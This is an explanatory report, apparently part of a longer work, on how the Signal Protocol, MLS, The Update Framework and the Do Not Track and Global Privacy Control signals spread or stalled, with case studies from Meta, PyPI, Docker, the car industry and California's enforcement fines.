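The protocol spread to other apps without any standards body approving it. Ermoshina and Musiani call this "de facto standardisation" or "standardising by running code". In their account, developers see that a system works, reuse it in their own products, and come to treat it as the standard. By the time of their study, developers regarded forward secrecy as a minimum requirement for a new messaging app, largely because Signal and WhatsApp had it. OTR's developers updated their protocol in response.

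The two researchers surveyed 30 encrypted messaging projects, then studied a few closely, observing training sessions and online discussions. They and their colleagues did 52 interviews with developers and users between autumn 2016 and spring 2017. The article draws mainly on six of these interviews, with developers of apps based on Signal. The team found most of the developers through personal contacts, and one of the two researchers worked on usability for a messaging app. Their evidence about licences and payments comes mostly from people who competed with Signal or reused its work, so it gives one side of several disputes.

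Signal's code was public under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes software containing the code to publish their own source code too. Chris Ballinger, a developer of the app ChatSecure, said that WhatsApp, Facebook and Google signed large licensing agreements with Open Whisper Systems to avoid this requirement. The largest companies adopted the Signal Protocol even though they apparently had to pay, probably because good encryption was hard to find and the price was small for them.

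The protocol also had little documentation. Matthew Hodgson, who leads development of the messaging network Matrix, said Open Whisper Systems had put off writing a specification because going without one left it free to change the protocol and made the protocol more valuable as intellectual property. Open Whisper Systems published a draft in 2016, after pressure from Matrix and others. Until then, people who wanted to build a compatible version had to read the code, and Ballinger said Marlinspike could argue that the result infringed his copyright.

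Wire, a messaging company founded by former Skype developers, ran into this problem. Its chief technology officer, Alan Duric, said he offered to pay Marlinspike to review Wire's version of the protocol. By Duric's account, Marlinspike asked for 1.5 million to help with the implementation and later threatened to sue. Wire sued over the threat. Both sides then dropped their claims, and Wire kept its version.

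The lead developer of the app Conversations, a smaller project, built an encryption system called OMEMO on top of Signal's software library, although he said he did not have a strong background in cryptography. In *Federation*, another chapter of Ermoshina and Musiani's book, he describes working his way through the library because the cryptography was poorly documented. Sheffer and Farrel warn against relying on code in this way.

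Large companies could get expert help directly. When Facebook added the protocol to its Messenger app in July 2016, Open Whisper Systems checked the work and vouched for it (moxie0, 2016, *Facebook Messenger deploys Signal Protocol for end-to-end encryption*). Michael Rogers, lead developer of the app Briar, described such help as a possible business model in which the code stays free and companies hire the people who understand it.

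Relying on one small team had drawbacks for everyone else. In 2016, volunteers were maintaining LibreSignal, a version of the Signal app that did not need Google's notification service. Marlinspike told them to change the name and stop using his group's servers, and the volunteers ended the project that November. The official app began to work without Google's services a few months later.

Marlinspike defended central control on security grounds. If many organisations run their own versions, nobody can update them all when a flaw appears, and he believed such systems end up "stuck in time". Elijah Sparrow, who worked on the rival project LEAP, replied that people can't easily leave a central service if its owner does something they dislike. Sunde worried that a government could force Marlinspike to cooperate in secret. A single maintainer can protect a design from careless copies, but its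 users depend on that maintainer's judgement and income. In 2018 Acton, a WhatsApp founder who had left the company, eased the shortage of money by providing $50 million to start the Signal Foundation, which made him the project's main benefactor.

### Messaging Layer Security

Rival companies whose products must exchange encrypted messages need a written specification that none of them controls, so private help from one team works less well. The IETF developed one, called Messaging Layer Security (MLS), and published it as a formal standard in July 2023. Its drafters drew on the double ratchet, along with PGP and OTR.

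MLS improves on Signal's design mainly in large groups. Signal's protocol works between pairs of devices, so if someone leaves a group, the remaining members have to distribute new keys over pairwise connections, and the work grows with every member. MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a tree in which each branching point has its own key. When one member's key changes, the group usually has to replace only the keys between that member's leaf and the top of the tree. In a well-filled tree of 1,024 people, that is about ten keys instead of more than a thousand.

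Rich Communication Services (RCS), the successor to text messaging, shows why the written standard was useful. Google first added end-to-end encryption to RCS with the Signal Protocol, but only for chats in which everyone used Google's app. In March 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, published an RCS specification that uses MLS, and Apple announced that it would support the specification. Encrypted messages could then pass between iPhones and Android phones. Signal had shown almost a decade earlier that strong encryption could work for a billion people, but the phone makers and operators chose a design that many companies had written together.

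### Three defaults at one company

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and it made a different choice for each.

| Service | Encrypted chats available | Encryption by default | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2014 | Complete by April 2016 | Still the default |
| Messenger | July 2016 | From December 2023 | Still the default |
| Instagram | 2023 | Never | Removed on May 8, 2026 |

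On Messenger, people who wanted encryption had to start a separate "Secret Conversation". Marlinspike called this a big step and hoped that Facebook would extend it, which it did after more than seven years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later testified in court that safety concerns were "a large part of the reason why it took so long", as Tech Edition's *Meta to remove end-to-end encryption option from Instagram direct messages* reports. Child-safety campaigners argue that encrypted chats make it harder to detect people who abuse minors.

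*Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that Meta also spent years describing the change as technically difficult. That claim has some merit, because Messenger let people read their old messages from any web browser, which is harder to offer when the company's servers can't read the messages. But WhatsApp had completed its own change on seven platforms in about two years, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the delay.

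Meta withdrew encrypted chats from Instagram on May 8, 2026, after announcing the change in March. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* explains that Instagram can now access the content of direct messages, including images and voice notes. Meta said it removed the feature because very few people had turned it on. It directed people who wanted encryption to WhatsApp and, according to Digital Watch's *Meta removes encrypted messaging from Instagram DMs*, Messenger.

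*Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) rejects this argument. It argues that low use was the predictable result of Meta's own design, because Instagram's encryption was optional and available only in some regions. This criticism is persuasive. Over a billion WhatsApp users got encryption without having to choose it, and low use of an optional protection is weak evidence of how many people would want to keep it if they already had it. Meta may well have had other reasons, such as the pressure over child safety, but it did not give them as the basis for the decision.

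### Keys, backups and metadata

WhatsApp kept encryption on by default, but it gave users fewer warnings than Signal did. A contact's keys change when they get a new phone, and would also change if somebody were intercepting the conversation. The Signal app notifies all users of such a change, while WhatsApp in 2016 notified only those who had turned the notices on. WhatsApp also automatically resent undelivered messages using the new key. When critics attacked this in 2017, the company replied that people in many countries often change phones and SIM cards, and that it did not want their messages to get lost.

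Whether this counts as dilution is debatable. Marlinspike, the protocol's designer, described the optional notices in his own announcement without complaint, so he had accepted them. Most people would probably ignore frequent warnings that nearly always had a harmless cause. People at high risk, such as journalists, lost the most because they might not have known that they needed to change the setting.

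Cloud backups left a larger gap. WhatsApp let people save their chats to Google's or Apple's cloud storage, and for years those copies did not have end-to-end encryption. A contact's backup could expose even a careful user's messages. In 2021 WhatsApp added optional encrypted backups, protected by a password or a 64-digit key. WhatsApp can't restore a backup if the user loses the password or key, which helps explain why a company with so many users would hesitate to make encrypted backups the default.

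The protocol never hid metadata, which includes who messages whom and when. Ermoshina and Musiani found that none of the popular apps based on Signal hid it, though users often believed that Signal did. Signal limits the problem by storing very little, mainly when somebody installed the app and last connected. WhatsApp, by contrast, announced in August 2016, four months after it finished the encryption, that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, saying this would improve friend suggestions and advertisements and help fight spam. It also says that it does not keep logs of everyone's messages and calls.

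A messaging service that knows nothing about its users' contacts is more private but harder to start using, which is a practical reason to use phone numbers. Wire originally let people register only by email. Duric said that many downloaded the app but did not connect with one another, so Wire began using phone numbers and address books to help them find their friends. It later made phone numbers optional again.

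### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's scorecard

EFF tried to improve messaging apps by rating them. Its Secure Messaging Scorecard, from November 2014, was a table of dozens of products with a tick or a blank for each of seven questions:

1. Does the app encrypt messages in transit?
2. Does it use a key that the provider doesn't have?
3. Can users verify their contacts' identities?
4. Are past messages safe if somebody steals the keys?
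5. Is the code open to independent review?
6. Is there good documentation of the cryptographic design?
7. Has an independent security audit taken place?

For *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?*, Musiani and Ermoshina (2017) interviewed the EFF staff responsible for the scorecard. One of them said it was originally a checklist for developers, but "it backfired" because the public used it to choose apps. Every tick counted the same, so an app without end-to-end encryption could score as well as one with it. Some companies advertised their scores. The staff worried that people in countries such as Syria and Egypt would trust an unsafe product with their lives.

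The evidence behind the ticks was also uneven. EFF had awarded some based on private emails with developers, and one staff member estimated that auditing 40 apps properly would have taken a year. EFF withdrew the scorecard in August 2016. It then planned a guide that would sort apps into tiers and leave the top tier empty, because no app was both easy to use and safe against a powerful government.

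Musiani and Ermoshina credit the scorecard with starting a wider discussion of what good security means. There is less evidence that it changed the largest products. WhatsApp and Open Whisper Systems had been working together for about six months when EFF published the scorecard, so it can't have prompted that project. A company that wanted a better score still had to write its own encryption or get it from someone else.

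## The Update Framework: a secure updater that spread unevenly

The Update Framework (TUF) is a free design with open-source code for delivering software updates safely even after an attacker has stolen some of the signing keys. The signing service Sigstore and car industry suppliers built it into new systems. Docker, which distributes packaged software for servers, offered it as an option and is now removing it. The main repository for Python software approved it by mid-2020 but had not finished installing it by late 2025.

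Most programs regularly check a server for updates and install what it sends. Anyone who controls that server, or can impersonate it, may be able to send malicious code to every user. Developers often defend against this by signing updates with a private key, but a single stolen key can be enough for an attack. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins from August 2008. An attacker got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program, and Red Hat had no secure way to cancel those signatures. Fedora, a related Linux project, had to replace a key that might have been stolen, and sent users the new key in a package signed with the old one.

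An attacker can also do harm without forging anything. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps replaying an old reply from the server, so users never learn that a security fix exists.

TUF grew out of work at the Tor Project, a nonprofit that makes software for anonymous browsing. Mathewson (2009), a Tor developer, explained that no free update system for Windows or Mac met Tor's needs, so Tor designed its own, called Thandy, with money from Google. Thandy's designers assumed that an attacker might take over the main server. Justin Samuel and Justin Cappos, then at the University of Washington, worked with Tor's developers to turn these ideas into a framework for any updater. According to The Update Framework's *History*, the project has been at New York University since 2011.

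### Four signing roles

TUF divides the job of one signing key among four roles, each of which signs its own file:

- Root lists the keys that every role may use, including its own. Its keys should stay offline and sign very rarely.
- Targets lists the available updates, with the size and cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each. It can delegate some of the files to other people's keys.
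- Snapshot lists the current versions of the other roles' files, so that an attacker can't combine files from different dates. The 2010 paper called this role "release".
- Timestamp points to the latest snapshot. Its file expires quickly, so a server usually signs new ones automatically.

A role can also require several signatures, such as any two out of three keys.

Suppose a company's timestamp file lasts one day and its snapshot file lasts a week. On Monday a thief copies the timestamp key from the company's server and starts intercepting users' update requests. The company releases a security fix on Tuesday. The thief can't replace it with malware, because users' computers would reject any file the targets role has not listed. But the thief can keep signing new timestamps that point to Monday's snapshot, which hides the fix until that snapshot expires, at most a week later. Meanwhile,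 the company can use its root keys to name a new timestamp key, and any computer that receives the new root file will ignore the stolen key.

To install malware, the thief would need enough keys for each of the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles, or enough root keys. The protection therefore depends on storing the keys separately. Samuel and colleagues warned that a small organisation with too many keys would probably keep them in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all.

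### Docker Content Trust

Docker Hub is a large public library of container images, which are packages of software ready to run on a server. In 2015 Docker introduced Docker Content Trust, which used TUF to check who had published an image and whether anyone had altered it. Users had to turn it on; otherwise, a download never contacted the service that held the signatures.

Ten years later, in July 2025, Docker announced that it would retire the feature (Docker, 2025). Fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used it, and Docker said use had fallen significantly in recent years. The underlying code, Notary v1, no longer had maintainers. Docker's software also stored signing certificates without ever refreshing them, which made replacing them impractical. Easy key replacement was one of TUF's main purposes, so Docker's users were missing part of the benefit.

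Docker plans to shut the service down completely on December 8, 2026. It recommends newer tools that store signatures next to the image and need no separate service. Microsoft began phasing out the feature in its container library in March 2025 and will remove it in March 2028.

Docker had already built TUF into a major product, so a lack of working code can't explain the result. A better explanation is that TUF was an optional setting. Because it was optional, few people would notice if the code deteriorated, and Docker could retire it without disrupting most users.

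### The Python Package Index

Python programmers download shared code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), usually with a program called pip. Samuel and colleagues had built a trial version of TUF for PyPI by 2010. PyPI had just over 8,000 libraries then, and TUF's largest file was 460 KB after compression, about the same size as the index that users already downloaded.

*PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) formally proposed TUF for PyPI. A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a document in which developers suggest a change to Python or its tools. Under this proposal, PyPI would sign its packages automatically, so package authors would have nothing new to do.

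To make the process automatic, PyPI would have to keep some keys on its own servers. The proposal therefore protects users from a dishonest copy of PyPI or an attack on the network that delivers its files, but it doesn't fully protect them if someone breaks into PyPI itself. Full protection would require developers to sign their own packages, which Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2014) proposed in *PEP 480*, still a draft. TUF's designers thus postponed one of its strongest protections to make adoption easier.

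Even the smaller version has taken more than a decade:

| Date | Progress on PEP 458 |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Researchers propose it |
| 2018 | Facebook gives $100,000 for signing and malware detection on PyPI |
| Early 2019 | The proposal is on hold, officially for lack of funding |
| Mid-2020 | Approved, with work under way |
| July 2024 | Still not in production |
| May 2025 | 38 of 52 tasks on PyPI's checklist complete |
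| November 2025 | Code to connect PyPI to TUF still awaiting approval |

A PyPI maintainer, di (2022), set out the checklist in *Roadmap for PEP 458*. The pending code, Puehringer's *PEP458*, would leave TUF off by default at first. Pip's developers have marked their part of the work as blocked until PyPI finishes.

### Why PyPI moved slowly

Few people objected to the design. Trishank Kuppusamy opened a public discussion, *PEP 458*, in 2019. In it, Donald Stufft, who had the final decision on the proposal, called TUF the best option he had seen. According to the acceptance message in the same discussion, nobody appeared to have concerns about the content.

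Many objected to how the researchers presented the proposal. Paul Moore, a pip maintainer, called the document a "wall of text", and Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, felt that the researchers had worked out of the community's sight. Moore later said he couldn't support the proposal, though not "for any technical reasons". The researchers then rewrote the introduction and answered questions. A later message, *PEP 480 status, getting it ready to be reopened for discussion*, acknowledges that money had never been the only obstacle. Poor communication probably delayed approval, but it can't explain the delay in the years since.

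A more lasting problem was that TUF addressed an attack the maintainers had not yet seen. Steve Dower, a member of Python's security team, wrote in the *PEP 458* discussion that, as far as he knew, nobody had corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way TUF would detect. But people were uploading malicious packages every day. Another member of the team had received four reports of malicious content in the first four days of that month. TUF would not have stopped those packages, because PyPI would have signed them like any others.

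Stufft replied that attackers had already broken into similar repositories, such as RubyGems, and that connections from China were so slow that some people relied on unofficial copies of PyPI, with no way to check the files. Fixing these problems would have real benefits, but mostly for people who had little say in the decision. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes having the same conversation with people who run repositories today. He admits that on an ordinary day signing adds some extra work "and not much else you can see".

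Key management explains less about PEP 458, which gave package authors no keys to manage, than about the lack of progress on PEP 480. PyPI had long let authors sign packages with PGP, the encryption tool that also made email users manage their own keys. The announcement *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* reports that almost no authors did, and that nearly two-thirds of the past year's signatures came from keys that nobody could meaningfully validate. One person replied that PyPI's administrators were partly to blame because they had hinted for years that they would remove the feature.

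PyPI also had few people to do the work. Stufft explained that the maintainers couldn't tell volunteers what to work on and had to judge contributions as they came in. TUF's developers had code but needed the maintainers' attention. Puehringer asked in his code submission whether there was "Any chance to get some feedback". The quality of the code was not the obstacle, at least by 2025. X41 D-Sec's *Code Review of RSTUF* (2025) examined the service that would run TUF for PyPI and found no security issues in 22 person-days of work.

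In the discussion that jku (2020) opened in *Implement PEP-458*, pip maintainer Moore said that pip's code was already so complex that its core maintainers struggled to follow it. TUF would also have taken over downloads, which pip's developers were trying to improve. Although TUF's code was free, it still had to be fitted into pip, and pip's volunteers would have had to maintain it for years.

Yet PyPI could add a large security feature quickly. In November 2024, PyPI (2024) introduced attestations, signed statements that link a package to where it was built. Google's security team and the security company Trail of Bits had done the work in about a year. According to Sigstore, projects that already used PyPI's automated publishing and its standard GitHub tool got attestations by default. Outside engineers had also worked on TUF, so a shortage of volunteers only partly explains why TUF took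 longer. Attestations fitted into PyPI's existing publishing system, helped with attacks the maintainers were seeing, and didn't have to wait for changes to pip.

Simpler measures had meanwhile reduced the urgency. After a break-in at another Python website in January 2013, PyPI began requiring encrypted connections and adopted stronger hashes. Kuppusamy and colleagues considered these steps necessary but insufficient. Programmers can also record the hash of each package they use and have their software reject anything different. Schütze notes in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (2026) that this would protect them even if someone hacked PyPI. But Nesbitt points out that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, and the file may have been malicious from the start.

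Recent events support the researchers' case that these measures leave gaps. In October 2026, *Information for Python users regarding eMudhra / emSign CA certificate security incident* (Larson, 2026) told people to update their software urgently, because a problem at one certificate authority could let attackers intercept connections to PyPI. Samuel and colleagues had warned about this kind of dependence 16 years earlier. The same month, *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) reported that only two of 25 popular package managers, tested against a compromised repository, checked the integrity of every package they downloaded.

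The simpler measures worked well enough that TUF seemed less urgent, and the attacks that did occur kept drawing attention to other problems. In July 2026, PyPI responded to the risk of stolen publishing credentials by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This is a much smaller change than TUF and deals with a different attack.

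### Uptane and the car industry

Carmakers increasingly update their vehicles' computers wirelessly, and a malicious update could endanger the people inside. Uptane is a version of TUF for vehicles. It uses two repositories, one that lists all approved software and another that specifies what each car should install, and the car checks them against each other.

New York University, the Southwest Research Institute and the University of Michigan developed Uptane with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. AI Online's *ATS is integrating the Uptane security framework for over-the-air software updates* reports that the developers consulted regulators, carmakers and the suppliers behind 78% of vehicles on US roads. By contrast, van Rossum and Moore felt that the researchers had not involved the wider Python community enough in the PyPI proposal.

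In June 2017 the German supplier ATS announced that it had built Uptane into its products. Cappos called the industry's response surprisingly warm, according to Texas Public Radio's *Software Protecting Future Cars Starts To Make Inroads* (2017). By 2018 Automotive Grade Linux, a shared software project for the car industry, included ATS's open-source version of Uptane. An industry standards body published the first formal Uptane standard in July 2019.

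It is hard to tell how many cars use Uptane. An older version of Uptane's *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles* predicted that more than a third of new cars on US roads would include it within a few years. The project also claimed "several major automakers" as users but did not name them, saying the industry is secretive. The public evidence is therefore much better for suppliers than for carmakers. Uptane also lists one adopter whose software removes the Uptane checks and keeps only those from TUF, for customers who find the full system too complex.

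Regulation doesn't fully explain the early interest. The United Nations rules on vehicle software updates date from 2020, three years after ATS's announcement, and the United States does not apply them. Companies may have expected rules, since regulators took part in the design. Carmakers also had a more direct incentive, because they are responsible for their vehicles and could face an expensive recall after an attack. Suppliers could sell them security as part of a paid product, whereas PyPI gave its service away.

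### Sigstore

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-term key to protect. People who check the signatures still need a safe way to get Sigstore's own keys and to learn when those keys change. Sigstore's signature-checking software does this automatically through TUF.

Personal ties made it easier for Sigstore to adopt TUF. Nesbitt traces the connection between the two projects to Santiago Torres-Arias, who studied under Cappos, contributed to TUF and then helped create Sigstore. In 2021 he was one of five people who held the keys to Sigstore's root of trust. PyPI's maintainers, by contrast, had to learn TUF from outsiders.

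Sigstore also had no existing users or software to convert, and the same was largely true of wireless updates in cars. But having little to convert was not enough for Docker, which added TUF when containers had few other ways to check signatures. Sigstore's advantage was that its users never had to switch TUF on.

Through Sigstore, TUF now reaches some of the people it missed before. Docker recommends Sigstore as one replacement for Docker Content Trust, and PyPI's attestations also rely on Sigstore. In both cases, TUF protects the keys that people use to check signatures, but it does not protect the downloads directly or show whether a package is the latest version.

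## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: a browser signal before and after it had legal force

Do Not Track (DNT) and Global Privacy Control (GPC) are browser settings that let people object to certain uses of their browsing data. Both add one line to each request the browser sends. Researchers prototyped DNT in 2009 and every major browser offered it by the end of 2012, but most websites ignored it, which the law allowed. GPC, introduced in 2020, uses the same mechanism to invoke a right created by a California law. California has since fined companies that ignored GPC, although many sites still set advertising cookies for people who send it.

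### The header

When someone opens a news page, the browser usually also fetches advertisements, measurement scripts and invisible images called pixels from other companies. These companies can recognise the same browser on many sites, often with a cookie, a small file that they store in the browser and read later. They use the combined record of visits to choose advertisements.

Every request carries headers, which are lines of text with details about the request. A browser with both signals turned on might send this:

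```
GET /news HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Both signals take effect only if the website's operator writes code that looks for the header and changes what the site does. Browser makers can reject a certificate they distrust, but they can't use a header to control what a site does with data.

DNT also had a value of 0, for people who consented to tracking, and a site could reply with a "Tk" header to state whether it honoured the request. W3C's draft specification, *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), is simpler. It allows only the value 1 and has servers ignore anything else. Its editors made the header impossible to extend because developers had tended to check earlier headers for an exact match, which extra text would break. They credit the DNT designers with many of the underlying concepts.

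California's rules specify what a site must do when it receives a GPC signal. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) gives the example of Noelle, who visits an online shop while logged in to her account. The shop must stop selling and sharing her data for both that browser and her account, including offline sales of the data. It may ask her to consent, but the opt-out stands unless she does. If a customer later logs in from a device that doesn't send the signal, the shop can't treat the missing signal as consent. For a visitor it can't identify, the shop must apply the opt-out to the browser and any profile linked to it.

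### Do Not Track reaches the browsers

In the 2000s, people who disliked targeted advertising had to opt out with each advertising network separately. The networks stored these choices in cookies, so anyone who cleared their cookies also erased their opt-outs. In July 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm wrote a Firefox add-on that sent a general objection to tracking as a header in the browser's web requests. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea of a Do Not Track mechanism in December 2010.

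*Universal Opt Out Option for Web Tracking Drafted* (McCaney, 2011) reports that Mozilla added the Do Not Track option to Firefox in early 2011 and that Internet Explorer 9 and Safari soon followed. Chrome had it by late 2012. This was much faster than The Update Framework's progress at PyPI, probably because browser makers had little to do beyond adding a checkbox and sending one line. Websites and advertising companies had to do the harder part, and they stood to lose money by doing it.

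### The argument over "track"

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, formed a working group that included browser makers, publishers, advertisers and privacy experts. In November 2011 it published two drafts, one that defined the signal and another that was meant to define tracking and explain how a site should comply. McCaney reported that both could become official standards by mid-2012. The W3C wanted to protect privacy while respecting business models that "rely heavily on advertising revenue", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W3C Work Group Releases “Do Not Track” Draft Documents*.

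The group could describe the header fairly easily but couldn't agree on what a site should do when it received one. Privacy advocates wanted outside companies to stop collecting data that could identify a browser across sites. Advertisers were willing to stop using such data to target ads but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research and measuring results. Under the advertisers' version, a person who turned on DNT would see fewer targeted ads, but companies would still record much the same information.

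In June 2013 three advertising trade groups submitted their own version of the compliance rules (NAI, DAA and DMA, 2013). The working group's chairs rejected it the next month. One of the three, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which sets privacy rules for the online advertising industry, left the working group that September, according to the National Law Review.

### Microsoft's default

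Microsoft had made agreement harder in May 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send DNT by default. The group's drafts treated the signal as a person's own choice. A compliance draft (W3C, 2014) still covered only browsers whose settings met its rules on how users express a preference.

Advertisers objected on the same ground. At a White House event in February 2012, the DAA had promised to honour the header for people who had made an informed choice. It argued that a header Microsoft turned on for everybody did not show what any particular person wanted. The industry also said that sites would lose much of the advertising income that pays for free content if they had to obey such a header. People who objected to tracking could already use the industry's own opt-out pages. In October 2012 the DAA announced that its rules did not require companies to honour signals set by browser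 makers, and Yahoo said it would ignore those from Internet Explorer 10.

Some engineers agreed. Roy Fielding of Adobe, an editor of W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2012), changed the widely used Apache web server to discard the header when Internet Explorer 10 sent it. Apache's developers later undid the change.

The advertisers were right that a default signal can't distinguish people who object to tracking from people who never opened the settings. But a default that allows tracking has the same problem, since people who never opened the settings haven't agreed to tracking either. Microsoft's default gave advertisers a reason to refuse DNT, though it probably wasn't the main obstacle. Most advertising companies also ignored signals from Firefox users, who had to turn DNT on themselves, and general acceptance still did not follow after Microsoft dropped its default in April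 2015.

### Decline

A sizeable minority of people turned DNT on, but very few companies responded to it. Roughly a tenth of desktop Firefox users had it on in 2012 and 2013, by Mozilla's counts, and about 23% of American adults said they had enabled it in a 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo. The companies that honoured the signal included Pinterest, Medium and, until 2017, Twitter. Google told Chrome users that most websites, including its own, would not change their behaviour in response to it.

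California passed a law about DNT in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored DNT. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the law's text.

The W3C group continued without the DAA and in 2015 asked developers to try out its DNT specification. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the design. Apple removed DNT from Safari that year, saying trackers could use the setting to help tell browsers apart. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in early 2025 and pointed users to GPC. Chrome apparently still offered DNT in July 2026.

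### Global Privacy Control

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gave residents the right to tell businesses to stop selling their personal information. Exercising that right separately on every website would have been impractical, and the state's regulations required businesses to accept a general browser signal as a valid request.

Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University and Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law proposed such a signal at the W3C in April 2020. According to the *Technical Report* (2025) on web privacy proposals, their partners included the browser makers Mozilla, Brave and DuckDuckGo, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Consumer Reports, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. In 2021 California's attorney general confirmed that businesses had to honour GPC. Soltani later became the first executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, known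 as CalPrivacy, which now enforces the law alongside the attorney general.

GPC's designers therefore didn't need the W3C to settle what the signal required. The W3C adopted GPC as an official project only in November 2024, more than two years after the first fine, and the specification is still a draft. GPC's editors told the W3C's technical reviewers in August 2026 that at least five states require businesses to honour such signals, while PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, found counts of up to twelve. GPC is the only signal on Colorado's list of approved signals.

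### Fines

The first case was against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora let other companies install tracking software on its site in exchange for services such as better advertising. Those companies could see which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a shopper put in the basket. The attorney general treated this exchange as a sale, although Sephora received services rather than money, and said that a GPC signal had the same force as a click on the site's opt-out link.

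California has since announced at least seven more settlements or fines that involved failures to honour opt-out signals:

| Company | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million |
| Federal Express | November 2026 | $2.975 million |
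| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 |

These penalties total about $13.4 million, and most also covered other violations. Disney responded to GPC only on the device that sent it, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. The law firm Willkie (2026) reported that PlayOn, which sells tickets for school sports, did not recognise the signals and instead sent people to opt-out pages run by the DAA and the Network Advertising Initiative. Both bodies had backed the advertisers' rival DNT text in 2013, and their voluntary opt-outs did not satisfy the law.

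Ignoring a single signal can produce several violations. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) explains that some trackers on the vehicle maker's site directed the browser to an advertising company, which then caused the browser to send data to others. CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit.

The orders also regulate how companies work. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile devices, and review each new tracker before adding it, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). In a related case, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising companies until it could certify that it complied. Federal Express received similar testing requirements. It had falsely denied selling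 or sharing any personal information, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026).

### How many sites comply

Declared support for GPC has grown greatly. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that in November 2022 only 18 sites in its sample had the file that announces GPC support. The number reached 56 when California began enforcing a stronger version of the CCPA, then levelled off. By August 2026 more than 385,000 websites had such a file, according to the editors' submission in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026). The two counts cover different sets of sites, and the file is only a site's own claim of support.

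An audit suggests that many popular sites still don't honor GPC. In March 2026 webXray, a company that audits websites for trackers, visited 7,634 popular sites from a California address with GPC turned on. PPC Land reports that 55% still set advertising cookies and that Google failed to respect the signal in 86% of cases. The audit also tested eleven Google-certified products that websites use to manage consent, and none blocked Google's cookies after an opt-out. webXray estimated the total potential liability at $5.8 billion, hundreds of times what the eight companies above agreed to pay.

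The 55% figure doesn't directly count illegal behaviour. According to slides by Zimmeck and colleagues, Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told a CalPrivacy hearing that a publisher can honour an opt-out in several ways. It can stop loading outside companies' code, load the code without sending personal data, or send data under terms that restrict its use. Google says it takes the last approach by showing only non-personalised advertisements, so one of its cookies may appear even when it has limited its use of the data. An outside test can detect the cookie but not how the data is later used. Still, the enforcement cases show that some large companies did keep sharing data.

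Another test suggests that GPC has a partial effect. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii et al., 2025) found that turning it on reduced a class of hard-to-refuse tracking cookies by about 30% on average.

Part of the problem is that a page loads its parts one after another, so an outside tracker may load before the software that handles the visitor's privacy choice. The browser sends GPC with the first request, so a site can read it before loading anything else. Wilson's team found 223 outside companies whose code reads GPC, including 101 that use it without the advertising industry's signals. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would expressly recognise GPC and require businesses to honour signals before they deploy trackers used for selling or sharing data.

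GPC also has gaps that better compliance wouldn't close. The header reaches only the companies the browser contacts directly. If a publisher's server passes the data on, the recipient may never learn that the person objected. A company can also keep using the data it collects on its own site, and critics argue that this favours large platforms over smaller competitors.

### The browser requirement

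Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo support GPC, but Chrome, Safari and Edge users have needed an extension. From January 1, 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers operating in the state to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 after vetoing an earlier version in 2024.

In January 2026 a volunteer offered code to add GPC to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, and cited the new law as a reason (Czarnecki, 2026, *Intent to Prototype*). He asked whether the signal should be on by default, as it is in Brave. A Chromium engineer welcomed the prototype but suggested leaving the settings and explanations to each browser maker.

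The law requires browsers to offer the signal, so a company could comply by leaving it off until the user finds the setting and turns it on. Docker Content Trust and Instagram's encrypted chats show how few people may turn on an optional protection. GPC's specification allows a browser to send the signal by default if that matches what its users expect. Advertisers refused to accept a similar default from Microsoft, but under California's rules a business can't reject a signal merely because the user didn't turn it on by hand.

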